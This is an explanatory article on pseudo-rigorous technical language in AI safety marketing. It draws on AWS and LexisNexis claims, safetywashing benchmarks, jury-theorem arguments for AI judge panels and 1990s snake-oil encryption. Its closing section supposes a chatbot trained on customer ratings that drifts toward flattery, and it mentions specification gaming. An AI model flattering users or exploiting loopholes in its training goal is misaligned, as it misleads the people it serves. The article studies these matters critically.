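# Pseudo-rigorous technical language in AI safety marketing and how to detect it

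## What counts as pseudo-rigorous language

Pseudo-rigorous language is technical wording that suggests a proof, a scientific law or a measurement that does not exist or that supports only a weaker claim. It is common in AI safety marketing, meaning the public claims companies and researchers make to gain customers, funding or standing for an AI system they call safe, or for a product they say makes other systems safe. "Provably", "guaranteed" and "verified" have exact meanings in mathematics and engineering, and many sellers use them correctly, so the words alone are not a reason to distrust a claim.

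Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, used the phrase "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), an announcement about a feature that checks a chatbot's answers against a set of rules. A bank manager who reads the phrase will probably conclude that any answer that passes has been proven true.

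The product manual, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes something narrower. The customer uploads a document of rules, and a language model turns it into formal logic with a list of variables. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into those variables. Software then checks whether the result agrees with the rules, and only this last step is a proof. In AWS's own example of the limit, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

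In the same sentence of the announcement, AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses. It names no test set there, and "up to" gives only a maximum, so a score of 80 percent on one bank's documents would be consistent with the claim. The announcement's wording therefore fits the definition of pseudo-rigorous language, while the manual's does not, even though AWS wrote both about the same product.

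### Specifications, theorems, assumptions and error rates

Four concepts are enough to analyze such a claim, and a mortgage example from AWS's blog for startups illustrates them. In *Prove It, Part 1*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that tells a borrower an 8 percent down payment is acceptable when the lender requires 20 percent.

A specification is the exact statement of the property a system should have. Here it is the rule that the down payment must be at least 20 percent. A theorem is a statement that follows logically from stated premises, for instance that approving this loan with 8 percent down contradicts the rule. An assumption is a claim the theorem relies on without proof. Here the assumptions are that the written rule matches the lender's real policy and that the translation into logic captured what the chatbot told the borrower. If either assumption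 fails, the theorem is still true, but the lender can no longer conclude anything about the loan from it.

An error rate is a measurement: the share of cases a system gets wrong, on a particular set of cases and under a particular definition of "wrong". Change the cases or the definition and the rate changes. LexisNexis, the legal publisher, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, record. A company executive later explained to Legal Dive that "linked" means the user can check the reference through a hyperlink. The researchers tested the tools on legal queries, and Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* gives their result as more than 17 percent for the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products alike. LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a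 much lower rate. The advertisement and the 17 percent could both be accurate, since a working link can sit under an answer that misdescribes the case. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the study, complained that providers had not even precisely defined "hallucination". (The 17 percent is no guide to the current products: LLRX, a legal research site, warned in 2026 that the study appears to cover older versions.)

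### The two conditions

A claim is pseudo-rigorous when its wording leads its intended readers to believe that a proof, a law or a measurement supports it, but that support is absent or supports only something weaker. "Our assistant is very safe" doesn't qualify, even if it is false, because it doesn't imply any such support. A claim with a matching proof doesn't qualify either. For example, Buliani and colleagues say that AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps one cloud customer's computing separate from another's, has about 260,000 lines of machine-checked proofs. Their description names the property and the kind of evidence for it, so a specialist knows what to ask for.

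*The Only AI Platform Mathematically Safe Enough for Defense*, a headline from the data-integration company Conexus, appears with no theorem or specification of "safe" alongside it. Another Conexus piece, *Take your AI Capabilities beyond simple reasoning*, does describe a theorem prover, which rejects a program in the company's data language if the program could produce records that break an integrity constraint (a rule such as "every order has a customer"). That is a real and useful guarantee about data, but it falls far short of mathematical safety for military AI.

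A claim can use correct mathematics and still not be rigorous. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett et al., 2025) argues that the field mostly equates rigor with applying methods correctly. It adds five other facets, including conceptual rigor (whether the terms are clear) and interpretative rigor (whether the conclusions follow from the findings). Pseudo-rigorous claims usually fail one of these two. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives what amounts to a standard for correct use, which is to state what is being claimed, under what assumptions it holds and how far the conclusion extends.

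### Neighbouring faults

Ordinary jargon can be hard to read, but it isn't pseudo-rigorous. "Satisfiability modulo theories", a phrase in the AWS blog post, refers to a well-understood method that software uses to decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. A lay reader may find the phrase as imposing as "mathematically safe", but a specialist can look it up and check whether the product uses the method.

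Puffery is praise too vague to test. Conexus' slogan *Where Certainty Matters Most* is an example, though the word "certainty" brings it close to a testable claim.

Pseudo-rigorous language is different from honest error, fraud and AI washing, although the categories overlap. A company makes an honest error if it publishes a 2 percent error rate, finds that its script counted some test cases twice and corrects the figure. It commits fraud if it ran no test and knowingly invented the figure to win a contract, and the invented figure is also pseudo-rigorous. Fraud depends on what the seller knew, while the legal test of deception depends on what a reasonable customer would understand. AI washing means overstating what a product's AI does or falsely claiming that the product uses AI, as when a shopping app advertises automated checkout while contractors type in the orders. A seller can do this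 without using any technical terms.

The measurements behind safetywashing can be sound. Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) was an early use of the word. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as misrepresenting gains in general capability as advances in safety. To see where the risk lies, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used the first principal component of these scores, the weighted combination along which the models differ most, as a single capability score. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then correlated each safety benchmark with that score across the models.

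One of the benchmarks was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that developers use to test "alignment" (a word with several meanings, here roughly how much people like the answers). Its correlation with capability was 78.7 percent, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise and advertise progress on alignment, with every figure in the advertisement correct. Because the score is so closely correlated with capability, a rise in it is poor evidence of a separate safety gain, and an advertisement that presents it as one meets both conditions of the definition. The correlation does not show that any developer has done this.

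### Claims by people who believe them

Neither condition depends on what the speaker thinks. A disagreement between two philosophers about bullshit, which both used as a serious term, helps explain why it is better to leave the speaker's thoughts out.

*On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) defines bullshit by the speaker's "indifference to how things really are". A liar steers the listener away from what he believes is true, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, which may happen to be true. Frankfurt counted advertising among the richest sources of bullshit, and he thought it unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they do not understand. A marketing department that has to write about formal verification is in that position.

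G. A. Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* examines text marked by "unclarifiable unclarity", which nobody can make clear without turning it into a different statement. Cohen credits Arthur J. Brown with a test for it. If adding or removing a "not" leaves a sentence exactly as plausible as before, the reader had not grasped any claim in it. The invented slogan "trust is conserved across agent boundaries" fails this test because "trust is not conserved across agent boundaries" sounds just as reasonable. "Our hallucination rate is under 0.001 percent" passes because its denial would matter a great deal to a buyer. That claim may still have no evidence behind it, and Cohen lists arguments grossly deficient in logic or evidence as a separate variety of bullshit.

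Cohen's account of bullshit fits sincere authors better than Frankfurt's because Cohen explicitly allowed that honest people can produce it. An engineer who has persuaded herself that she has discovered a conservation law of trust cares about the truth, so Frankfurt's description does not apply to her. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, makes the same point about the wellness author Deepak Chopra, who might care deeply whether his statements are true. Prospect recounts Frankfurt's fair reply that Cohen never defined "clear". For product claims, an evaluator can get around this difficulty by asking the seller to restate the slogan as a specification together with a theorem or a measured rate. The seller often responds with a smaller claim that the evaluator can judge.

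Cohen also advised critics to attack the product, "which is visible, and not the process, which is not". Outsiders can read a web page but can rarely find out what its author believed.

### Who makes the claims, and why buyers struggle to sort them

Companies that sell guardrails and governance tools, which filter or restrict what an AI system does, have the most obvious motive to use pseudo-rigorous language, because they sell assurance. In March 2026 one of them, VectorCertain, announced in a press release that 38 researchers had "just proved" its founding thesis, that AI agents cannot govern themselves. The study, *Agents of Chaos*, examined failures in current agents. Those failures are good evidence about the agents studied, but much weaker evidence that no AI agent can govern itself.

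Makers of AI systems use the same vocabulary. Kodamai, which sells AI agents to businesses, calls its agents "provably correct" and says that each has a formally verified interface contract. Such a contract normally specifies the form of what a component sends and receives. An agent at Kodamai's first customer, a flour-milling company, could send a well-formed order for the wrong quantity of wheat unless the contract also specifies the right quantity.

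The remaining group writes papers and proposals partly to attract money or standing. Leaving the central term undefined is an old habit. Nguyen notes that the proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name was meant to secure funding and did not define intelligence. It did, however, call its main claim a "conjecture", so readers could tell that the claim was unproven.

Buyers cannot easily reward careful sellers. The economist George Akerlof explained why in his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the guardrails on sale work well, are worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and cost $80,000 to supply. The other half do little, are worth $20,000 and cost $10,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price the good suppliers lose money and leave the market. Once buyers realise that only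 weak products remain, the price falls to $20,000.

The quality of a safety product, unlike that of a car, can stay hidden long after the purchase, which makes the product what economists call a credence good. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a company that handles 20,000 requests a year has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures that year, even with no protection ((1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.82). About four out of five buyers of a useless filter would therefore see no failures in the first year and might well recommend it. Buyers of encryption software faced a similar problem with the products that security experts called snake oil.

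Akerlof mentioned guarantees as one remedy, because a seller who must pay for defects has a reason to avoid them. An advertisement can promise a "mathematical guarantee" without putting any of that risk on the seller. A real proof or an independent test could separate good products from bad because it is hard to fake, but even a bad supplier can easily use the vocabulary of proof.

### A true theorem in a misleading place

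The definition has to cope with claims in which every sentence is true. Suppose a seller has nine AI models vote on whether an answer is safe, and writes: "By Condorcet's jury theorem, majority voting approaches certainty as judges are added." The theorem is real, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes its family as carrying the message that crowds are wise "in suitable circumstances". The circumstances in the classic version are that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the voters err independently. The chance that a majority of n voters (n odd) is right is then

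P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k voters out of n. With p = 0.8 and nine judges, this gives 98 percent. If all nine always make the same mistakes, it stays at 80.

Language models are some way towards the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much independent information as two. Even with access to the correct answers, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's performance and what Condorcet's theorem would predict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best single model. The 87 percent is stronger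 evidence of shared errors, because a majority vote can score below the best model even when errors are independent, if enough of the other models are weak.

Adding judges does not fix this. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows, in a simple model of correlated voters, that some error remains however large the committee grows. In the extreme case where every judge gets the same one question in ten wrong, a committee of a thousand judges will still get one in ten wrong.

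The seller's sentence would be fine in a textbook, but it is pseudo-rigorous on a product page. Readers there take it as a claim about the product, which doesn't meet an assumption the claim requires. The seller could fix this by reporting how often the panel itself was wrong on a described set of cases. That might still make a good advertisement, since *Nine Judges* cites earlier research in which panels of small, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets.

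A departure from a theorem's assumptions makes a claim pseudo-rigorous only if the advertised conclusion doesn't survive it. No assumption holds exactly outside mathematics, so counting every departure would condemn all applied mathematics. A slight correlation between judges would lower the 98 percent a little without undermining the seller's point. When nine votes carry only about as much information as two independent ones, however, the result no longer approaches certainty as promised.

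## What bogus encryption products taught buyers

Encryption software scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The output of a badly designed program looks just as unreadable. People soon notice if a word processor cannot print, as Counterpane Systems' *Review of TriStrata Public Information* (1998) points out, but an encryption program can scramble and unscramble every file correctly and still be insecure. Few buyers in the 1990s could analyze a cipher, the scrambling method, so cryptographers taught them to judge the advertising instead.

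In July 1996 Robert Rothenburg, under the name Deranged Mutant, posted *A Snake-Oil FAQ* to the cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in cryptography and privacy. His "red flags" included secret algorithms, "new types" of cryptography, anonymous experts and the word "unbreakable". He also listed technobabble, which he thought could hide that the seller didn't understand the product either. Curtin (1998), in *Snake Oil Warning Signs*, expanded the list with help from established researchers such as Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, and posted it every month to public discussion groups. Curtin compared new ciphers to new medicines, but noted that users of a bad cipher, unlike people who get sick from a bad drug, probably see no sign that anything is wrong.

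Neither version of the FAQ named products, but Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who ran Counterpane, did. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1999) quoted more than a dozen sellers under nine warning signs: pseudo-mathematical gobbledygook, new mathematics, proprietary cryptography, extreme cluelessness, ridiculous key lengths, one-time pads, unsubstantiated claims, security proofs and cracking contests. To defend judging a product by its wording, he compared the seller to a doctor who starts talking about "energy waves and healing vibrations." The patient has reason to worry, because medicine has a body of knowledge and the doctor seems not to know it. Cryptography has one too, so a seller who can't use its terms correctly is less likely to have built something good.

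### Meganet's Virtual Matrix

Schneier's main example of gobbledygook came from Meganet, whose product used a method called Virtual Matrix Encryption, or VME. Meganet's website described "a matrix of binary values which is infinity in size in theory" and which therefore contained no redundant values. The software looked up each piece of data in this matrix and recorded a pointer to the match. According to Meganet, a thief who decrypted the file would get only meaningless pointers.

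Schneier wrote that this made no sense even to an expert, but a lay reader can find part of the problem. A binary value is either 0 or 1, so the third entry in the matrix has to repeat one of the first two. Longer blocks of data would eventually repeat too, since there are only 256 different blocks of eight bits, for example. More seriously, the recipient needs the same matrix to follow the pointers. Nobody can store or send an infinite table, so both computers must generate it from something much shorter. The secrecy of the message then depends on how they generate it, which the description doesn't explain.

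Meganet also claimed to have proved that VME was as strong as the one-time pad, a method with a real proof of secrecy. According to Schneier's summary of the proof, Meganet explained how a one-time pad works, asserted that VME showed the same "phenomenon behavior patterns", and reported some statistical tests. Such tests check whether encrypted data looks random. Good ciphers pass them, but so can very bad ones. For example, the digits of pi pass standard randomness tests, but a cipher that hid messages by adding them would be useless once an attacker guessed where the digits came from.

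Cordian (1999), in *Million Bit Keys*, joked that VME must be good because Meganet had applied for patents in 72 countries and nobody had responded to its cracking challenge in eight months. An unanswered challenge is weak evidence, since it may only mean that skilled attackers chose to work on other things.

Meganet's founder complained that cryptographers criticized its product, VME, without trying to understand it. Schneier had not broken VME, and when he wrote about the company again four years later, in *Crypto-Gram* (2003), he argued that he didn't need to. Cryptographers assume that a cipher is broken until they have evidence that it isn't. The rule is harsh on an outsider with a good idea, but it leaves the work of providing evidence to the person who knows the design and wants to sell it.

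Some buyers applied no such rule. The US Department of Labor spent $3.8 million on Meganet products and never used them, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Award and Management of Contracts for Encryption Software Were Significantly Flawed* (2005). The official who wrote the department's requirements said in an email that she had taken them from "the Meganet book". She later said that this was a public brochure and that she had probably used it only for definitions. In the tests that staff recalled, Meganet employees opened, closed, encrypted and decrypted files on a department computer, which they could also have done with a worthless cipher.

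The audit does not show that the department discovered bad encryption. The auditors found no documents to support its reasons for dropping the software, and one of the products ran when they tried it. They also found serious irregularities in how the department had awarded the contract, so the marketing may not have won it.

### Million-bit keys

An attacker can always try every possible key, and a key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. This was a practical worry in the 1990s, when the standard American cipher was DES, which has 56-bit keys. Schneier noted in 1999 that amateurs could break it in 21 hours. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys.

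Meganet advertised "1 million bit symmetric keys" and contrasted them with the 40 to 160 bits its competitors offered. ("Symmetric" means that sender and recipient use the same key.) Key length matters when keys are short enough for an attacker to try them all. Beyond that point, an attacker looks for a flaw in the cipher or steals a password instead, and a longer key prevents neither.

Meganet tried to show that its rivals' keys were failing by listing the lengths that attackers had broken: 40 bits, then 48, then 56, and later 512. But the 512-bit key, unlike the others, was for public-key encryption, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. These keys have to be much longer because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts. Curtin's table lists a 512-bit public key as roughly equal to a 64-bit symmetric one. A reader who didn't know this would conclude that attackers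 had broken 256-bit symmetric keys long ago.

A large number is also easy to repeat. *Snake Oil That Will Not Die* (Cordian, 2003) passed on a news article that described Meganet's encryption as apparently unbreakable and competing products as offering "a maximum of 256 bits".

### The one-time pad

Unlike Meganet's matrix, the one-time pad has a real theorem behind it. Suppose a bank wants to send a branch the safe combination 7302. Both offices already hold the same secret list of random digits, the pad, which begins 5816. The bank adds the two numbers digit by digit, ignoring any carried tens, and sends the result, 2118. The branch subtracts the pad the same way and recovers 7302.

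An eavesdropper who sees 2118 learns nothing about the combination. If the pad was 5816, the message was 7302; if the pad was 1009, the message was 1119. Each of the 10,000 possible messages fits exactly one pad, and all 10,000 pads were equally likely. The chance of seeing 2118 was therefore 1 in 10,000 whatever the message was, and it follows by Bayes' rule that

P(message = m | ciphertext = c) = P(message = m), for every m and c,

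where the ciphertext is the scrambled message. More computing power doesn't help. Someone who tries every pad gets every possible combination, with nothing to mark the right one.

The proof holds only if the pad is truly random, at least as long as the message, known only to the two parties and never reused. If the bank uses the same digits for a second message, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The pad cancels out and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. Curtin cites the Venona project, in which American codebreakers read KGB messages encrypted with faulty pads.

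Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only secrecy. An attacker who doesn't know the pad can still change 2118 to 3118 in transit, and the branch will then read 8302.

The length condition rules the method out for most businesses. To send a megabyte secretly, two people must first exchange a megabyte of pad by another secure route, such as a courier. Counterpane calculated that a company with 1,000 employees would need 499,500 sets of pads, one for each pair of people, and would have to replace them as they ran out.

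In 1998 a company named TriStrata announced a one-time pad that did not have this problem. Its website claimed there was "simply no algorithm and no underlying pattern to break". Counterpane pieced together the likely design from public documents, a magazine article and conversations. In that design, a central server generated one megabyte of random data and gave the same copy to every user. The program then combined data from several positions in that block into a long stream of digits and used it as the pad.

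TriStrata described this "virtual keystream" as more than 10^30 bytes long. The shared one-megabyte block has about 2^20 positions, so there are (2^20)^5 = 2^100, or roughly 10^30, ways to set five pointers into it. Counterpane concluded that the system had a key of at most 100 bits, and perhaps as few as 60 if a known shortcut worked. A true one-time pad for a one-megabyte message needs about eight million secret random bits. The shared block can't supply them because thousands of users have it.

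TriStrata kept the one-time pad's name and the conclusion of its security proof, but dropped the proof's conditions on length and secrecy. Counterpane had no inside access and may have got details wrong, but the main objection doesn't depend on them. If both computers calculate the pad from a short key, the pad isn't random in the sense the proof requires. Such a system can still be secure, as Counterpane acknowledged, but its seller has to show that in another way.

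Readers of the cypherpunks list had noticed problems within weeks. One of them, replying in *Finally... a One-Time-Pad implementation that works!!!* (1998), asked how a truly random pad could come with a key-recovery system and no distribution problem. The same reader also pointed to TriStrata's estimate of how long it would take to "defeat" a message by trying every key. No such figure exists for a real one-time pad, because trying every key never reveals the message.

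A buyer who relied on reputation would have had a harder time, because Tech Monitor reported that Fred Piper, a mathematics professor and cryptographer at the University of London, championed TriStrata. By February 1999 the company had removed the phrase "one-time pad" from its website.

### Real proofs and what they leave out

Schneier put security proofs on his list because some, like Meganet's, were fake, and others, like IBM's, were mathematically correct but proved little about a product's security.

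The title of Cramer and Shoup (1998), *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, names the property the paper proves. Cryptographers usually define this property as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, picked at random, and must say which it was. Before answering, the attacker may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. Guessing succeeds half the time, and the system is broken if a feasible attack does noticeably better. Cramer and Shoup showed that anyone with such an attack could also solve mathematical problems that researchers believe to be intractable, and their abstract states that the proof relies on that belief.

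The researchers had made a conditional claim about one kind of attack, but the publicity that reached customers left out both the condition and the limit to that attack. ESJ's *IBM Releases Cryptosystem for Internet Traffic* (1998) described "a mathematically proven way to secure information" from aggressive hacking. In *New crypto from IBM* (1998), Curtin complained that IBM's press release called the system "unbreakable", a word he thought meaningless without a long list of qualifiers.

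Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, praised the paper and blamed the public relations department. He also warned that cryptographers had already broken IBM's previous "provably secure" system, Ajtai-Dwork, in at least three ways. They had attacked the assumptions around the proof without finding a mistake in the proof itself.

By 1999 he was saying that "mathematical proofs have little to do with actual product security", which goes too far. Shoup's *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* argues for rigorous proofs. Daniel Bleichenbacher gave that argument some support in 1998, when he showed that attackers could exploit a widely used form of RSA, the best-known public-key system, by sending it altered ciphertexts and watching how it responded. Cramer and Shoup's theorem rules out attacks of this type if its assumptions hold. A customer could reasonably prefer a product with such a proof,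 though the proof doesn't cover stolen passwords or programming errors. Proofs about AI systems can be useful in the same way, but they too depend on their assumptions and cover only some kinds of failure.

### When the warning signs fail

Curtin warned that most of his rules had exceptions, because a reputable company sometimes makes a good product and promotes it badly. Schneier called his own warning signs "neither necessary nor sufficient", and his blog posts collected under *Entries Tagged "snake oil"* include a later example. In 2007 a division of the aerospace company EADS announced "hacker-proof" encryption and claimed that all the computer technology in the world could not break it. "Snake oil, absolute snake oil," Schneier wrote. Two days later he added a correction from Bellovin, who explained that EADS had built a solid, high-assurance device for government use and that the trouble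 had started in marketing.

Bad products with good advertisements are a bigger problem for buyers. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, described them in 2002 in *Lessons Learned in Implementing and Deploying Crypto Software*. He wrote that anyone could by then get well-established ciphers, but programmers were using them badly. He called the result "naugahyde crypto", after an imitation leather. One of his examples is a program that encrypts files using Blowfish, a respected cipher, with a 128-bit key. Curtin and Schneier would find nothing wrong with that description. But the program calculates the key from a password of eight capital letters. There are only 26^8 of those, about 209 billion, so the key is only about as strong as a 38-bit one. A computer trying a million passwords a second would get through them all in two and a half days.

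Gutmann's objection means that warning signs lose value as sellers learn to avoid them. For example, if eight of ten weak products and two of ten good ones are advertised as "unbreakable", a product advertised without the word has a 20 percent chance of being weak. If six of those eight weak sellers then remove the word from their websites, the chance rises to 50 percent, the same as for a product picked at random.

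Meganet itself began using better terminology. In January 2005 it obtained a federal certificate under FIPS 140-2, the US government standard for encryption modules. Schneier (2007) explained in *Perpetual Doghouse* that the certificate covered the company's implementation of AES, the public standard cipher that replaced DES. Meganet's website advertised AES and VME as "Both Technologies Combined in One Certified Module!" A reader of Schneier's blog quoted the module's security policy, which listed VME as a non-approved algorithm that fulfilled none of the standard's requirements. The certificate was real, but buyers had to look up what it covered. Established companies have also been accused of misusing standard terms, as when the Federal Trade Commission challenged Zoom's description of its encryption.

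The older style has also survived. In 2009 a company named Singularics announced "Neutronics", a new branch of mathematics that supposedly let it decipher RSA. Schneier suggested that anyone who could do that should demonstrate it once. In 2019 Crown Sterling gave a sponsored talk at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, about patterns in prime numbers and what they meant for encryption. Audience members heckled the speaker, the organizers removed the talk from the conference website, and Crown Sterling sued the organizers.

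Crown Sterling then gave a demonstration in which it factored a 256-bit RSA key, splitting the public number into its two secret primes. Researchers had factored a 512-bit number in 1999, and by 2019 websites typically used 2,048-bit keys. The company did factor the key, but existing methods could have done the same, so the demonstration was no evidence for the new mathematics.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

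Like a bad cipher, an unsafe AI system may behave well in every demonstration and so be hard to tell from a good one. Sellers in both fields can also be sincere. Schneier thought most encryption products were "well-meaning but insecure", because anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. Counterpane likewise thought ignorance explained TriStrata's documents better than deceit did. A developer who tests her own safety filter with every attack she can think of has the same problem, since her failure to get past it may only mean that she hasn't thought of the right attack.

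Failure is often easier to define in encryption than in AI safety. Crown Sterling and its critics could agree on what it meant to factor a key, and Cramer and Shoup's game has a definite winner. "Safe" often has no such test. The same chatbot answer stating the lethal dose of a painkiller can be appropriate for a nurse and a serious failure for a suicidal teenager. Narrower claims are easier to test. People can agree on whether an answer contradicts a lender's written minimum down payment, so a seller who claims to detect such contradictions can be shown to be wrong.

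Cryptographers also have a tradition of attacking ciphers in public. When the US government looked for a replacement for DES, designers published fifteen candidates and cryptographers tried to break them. By September 1998, Schneier counted twelve remaining. A published cipher stays the same, so each year it survives adds to the evidence that it is secure. Researchers attack AI models in public too, but a company can change a model without changing its name, so last year's test results may describe a system that no longer exists.

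Some of the old warning signs therefore need changing for AI. Rothenburg, Curtin and Schneier all told buyers to beware of encryption based on neural networks, but most current AI systems are neural networks. Schneier also said that a company that won't discuss its algorithm must have something to hide. That is fair for a cipher, whose security should depend only on the key, but the maker of a filter for dangerous requests may have a good reason to keep its details from people trying to get round it. The maker has less reason to withhold its definition of "dangerous" or the number of dangerous requests that got through in testing.

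Cryptographers assume a cipher is broken until someone shows otherwise, but a buyer applying that rule to an AI safety filter should draw a weaker conclusion. One practical attack can expose every message a cipher protects, so cryptographers discard the cipher. A filter that stops nine dangerous requests in ten may still be worth buying, at least against people who won't keep retrying. If its seller calls it "provably safe" and offers no proof, the buyer should treat the claim as unsupported, but that alone doesn't make the filter useless.

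## Terms borrowed from physics and mathematics

A chatbot's "temperature" setting controls how random its choice of words is. Programmers took the word from physics because the formula that uses this setting also appears in the theory of heat. The borrowing is harmless because the setting is a definite number and nobody uses it to argue that chatbots obey the laws of heat.

A term borrowed from physics or mathematics supports the same kind of conclusions in AI when the author has defined the quantity, someone can measure it, and the conditions of the theorem that made the term useful hold there too. An author can ignore the theorem when using the term only as a convenient name, but not when announcing a new law or a proof of stability, because those conclusions depend on it.

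### Entropy

In the nineteenth century Rudolf Clausius defined the change in a body's entropy as the heat it absorbs divided by its temperature, provided the process is reversible. Ludwig Boltzmann later related entropy, S, to the number W of microscopic arrangements a body could have, with the formula S = k ln W. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. A freezer can lower the entropy of the water inside it without breaking this law because the freezer isn't isolated. It draws electricity and releases heat into the kitchen.

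Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a formula of the same form in 1948 to measure uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible outcome and the unit is the nat. If a language model gives two next words a 50 percent chance each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 90 and 10 percent it is 0.33, and if the model is certain it is zero. Developers can calculate this for every word a model produces and use it to find places where the model was unsure. No law makes it rise. An untrained model that gives 50,000 words equal probability has an entropy of 10.8 nats, and training brings that down.

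The shared name "entropy" gave Shannon's theory some of the prestige of physics. In his introduction to the theory, Weaver thought it most significant that it contained an entropy-like expression, and he quoted the astronomer Arthur Eddington's view that the second law of thermodynamics holds "the supreme position among the laws of Nature." So many fields adopted the vocabulary that by 1956, according to Noll's *Claude E. Shannon*, Shannon was complaining that information theory "has certainly been sold, if not oversold". His colleague John Pierce added that the nonsense people had written about the theory didn't make the theory itself nonsense.

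Authors who apply entropy to intelligence don't agree on how it changes. *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) postulates that intelligence lowers entropy locally and raises it globally. *The Nature of Intelligence* (2023) proposes "entropy conservation", and *Entropy Collapse* (2025) warns that feedback drives intelligent systems into a state of low entropy. These claims may not contradict each other, since the authors apply the word to different things, but a reader told that a product "controls entropy" can't tell whether that means raising or lowering it. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) is more careful because it measures intelligence only after fixing the level of description, the behavior to compare against, what counts as a valid outcome and how finely to observe it.

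### The Second Law of Intelligence

In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) proposes that an AI system without continual correction drifts away from its intended goals, much as a gas spreads to fill a room. He writes that the analogy with thermodynamics is "not merely metaphorical". If that were right, an AI system would need permanent upkeep to stay safe, and developers could calculate how much.

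The preprint starts from a finite list of goals that the system might pursue, each with a probability. "Ethical entropy" is the Shannon entropy of those probabilities, and Fadli describes it as a measure of divergence from intended goals. The main theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model in small steps based on random samples of data. Fadli states that without persistent corrective feedback the entropy never decreases, dS/dt ≥ 0. The proof assumes that the random noise in training is limited and that the loss, the score that training is meant to reduce, changes smoothly.

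A second result gives the minimum "alignment work" needed to stop the drift:

γ_crit = (λ_max / 2) · ln N.

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and λ_max describes how strongly the model responds to a change in its most sensitive direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters and λ_max = 1.2, the threshold is 0.6 × 22.67 = 13.6. Fadli tests a value 1.5 times as high, which is 20.4, so the arithmetic in the abstract is consistent. (A table in the preprint has small slips. It lists 13.64 for this model, and 29.58 and 37.78 for two larger systems where the formula gives 29.11 and 36.95.)

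According to the abstract, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model drifted from 0.32 to 1.69 nats without alignment work and stayed at 0.00 with it. But Fadli didn't train or test a language model. The simulation solved the preprint's own entropy equation numerically, and the 7 billion is a number in a formula. In that equation, alignment work pushes entropy down, and another term, which Fadli requires never to be negative, pushes it up. With alignment work set to zero, entropy could only go up.

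In one of the preprint's own checks, Fadli ran the simulation with only training noise, which raised the entropy from 0.32 to 1.12, and with only "specification gaming" (exploiting loopholes in the training goal), which raised it from 0.32 to 0.89. He suggests that the two interact, because together they raised it to 1.69. However, the separate increases of 0.80 and 0.57 add up to exactly the combined increase of 1.37, because the simulation's equation adds the two effects.

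Fadli calls the results "strong empirical confirmation" and gives a p-value of 4.19 × 10⁻¹⁷. That p-value shows only that two settings of one equation produce different outputs, and more runs would make it smaller still. (The reported averages and standard deviations also give a t-statistic of about 7, not the 14.2 in the text.)

A more basic problem with the definition is that entropy doesn't depend on which goal the system prefers. A chatbot that pursues helpfulness 90 percent of the time and flattery 10 percent has an ethical entropy of 0.33 nats, and so does one with those percentages reversed. A chatbot that only flatters has an entropy of zero. Fadli notes that zero means perfect alignment only if the remaining goal is the intended one, but later describes the simulated 0.00 as "near-perfect alignment" although the simulation didn't track which goal remained. A better measure of divergence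 would be −ln p, where p is the probability of the intended goal. It is 0.11 for the mostly helpful chatbot and infinite for the one that only flatters.

The flatterer also refutes the theorem. Suppose the chatbot starts undecided, at 50 percent each, and its developer trains it on customer ratings that reward flattery. Nobody corrects it. A simple version has one adjustable parameter θ, starting at zero, with

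p(flattery) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and loss = −ln p(flattery).

The loss is smooth, and without noise each training step makes flattery more likely. With a step size of 1, the entropy goes from 0.693 to 0.663 to 0.605 and continues towards zero. The chatbot's ethical entropy is falling even as it drifts away from its intended goal, which is the drift the law is supposed to describe.

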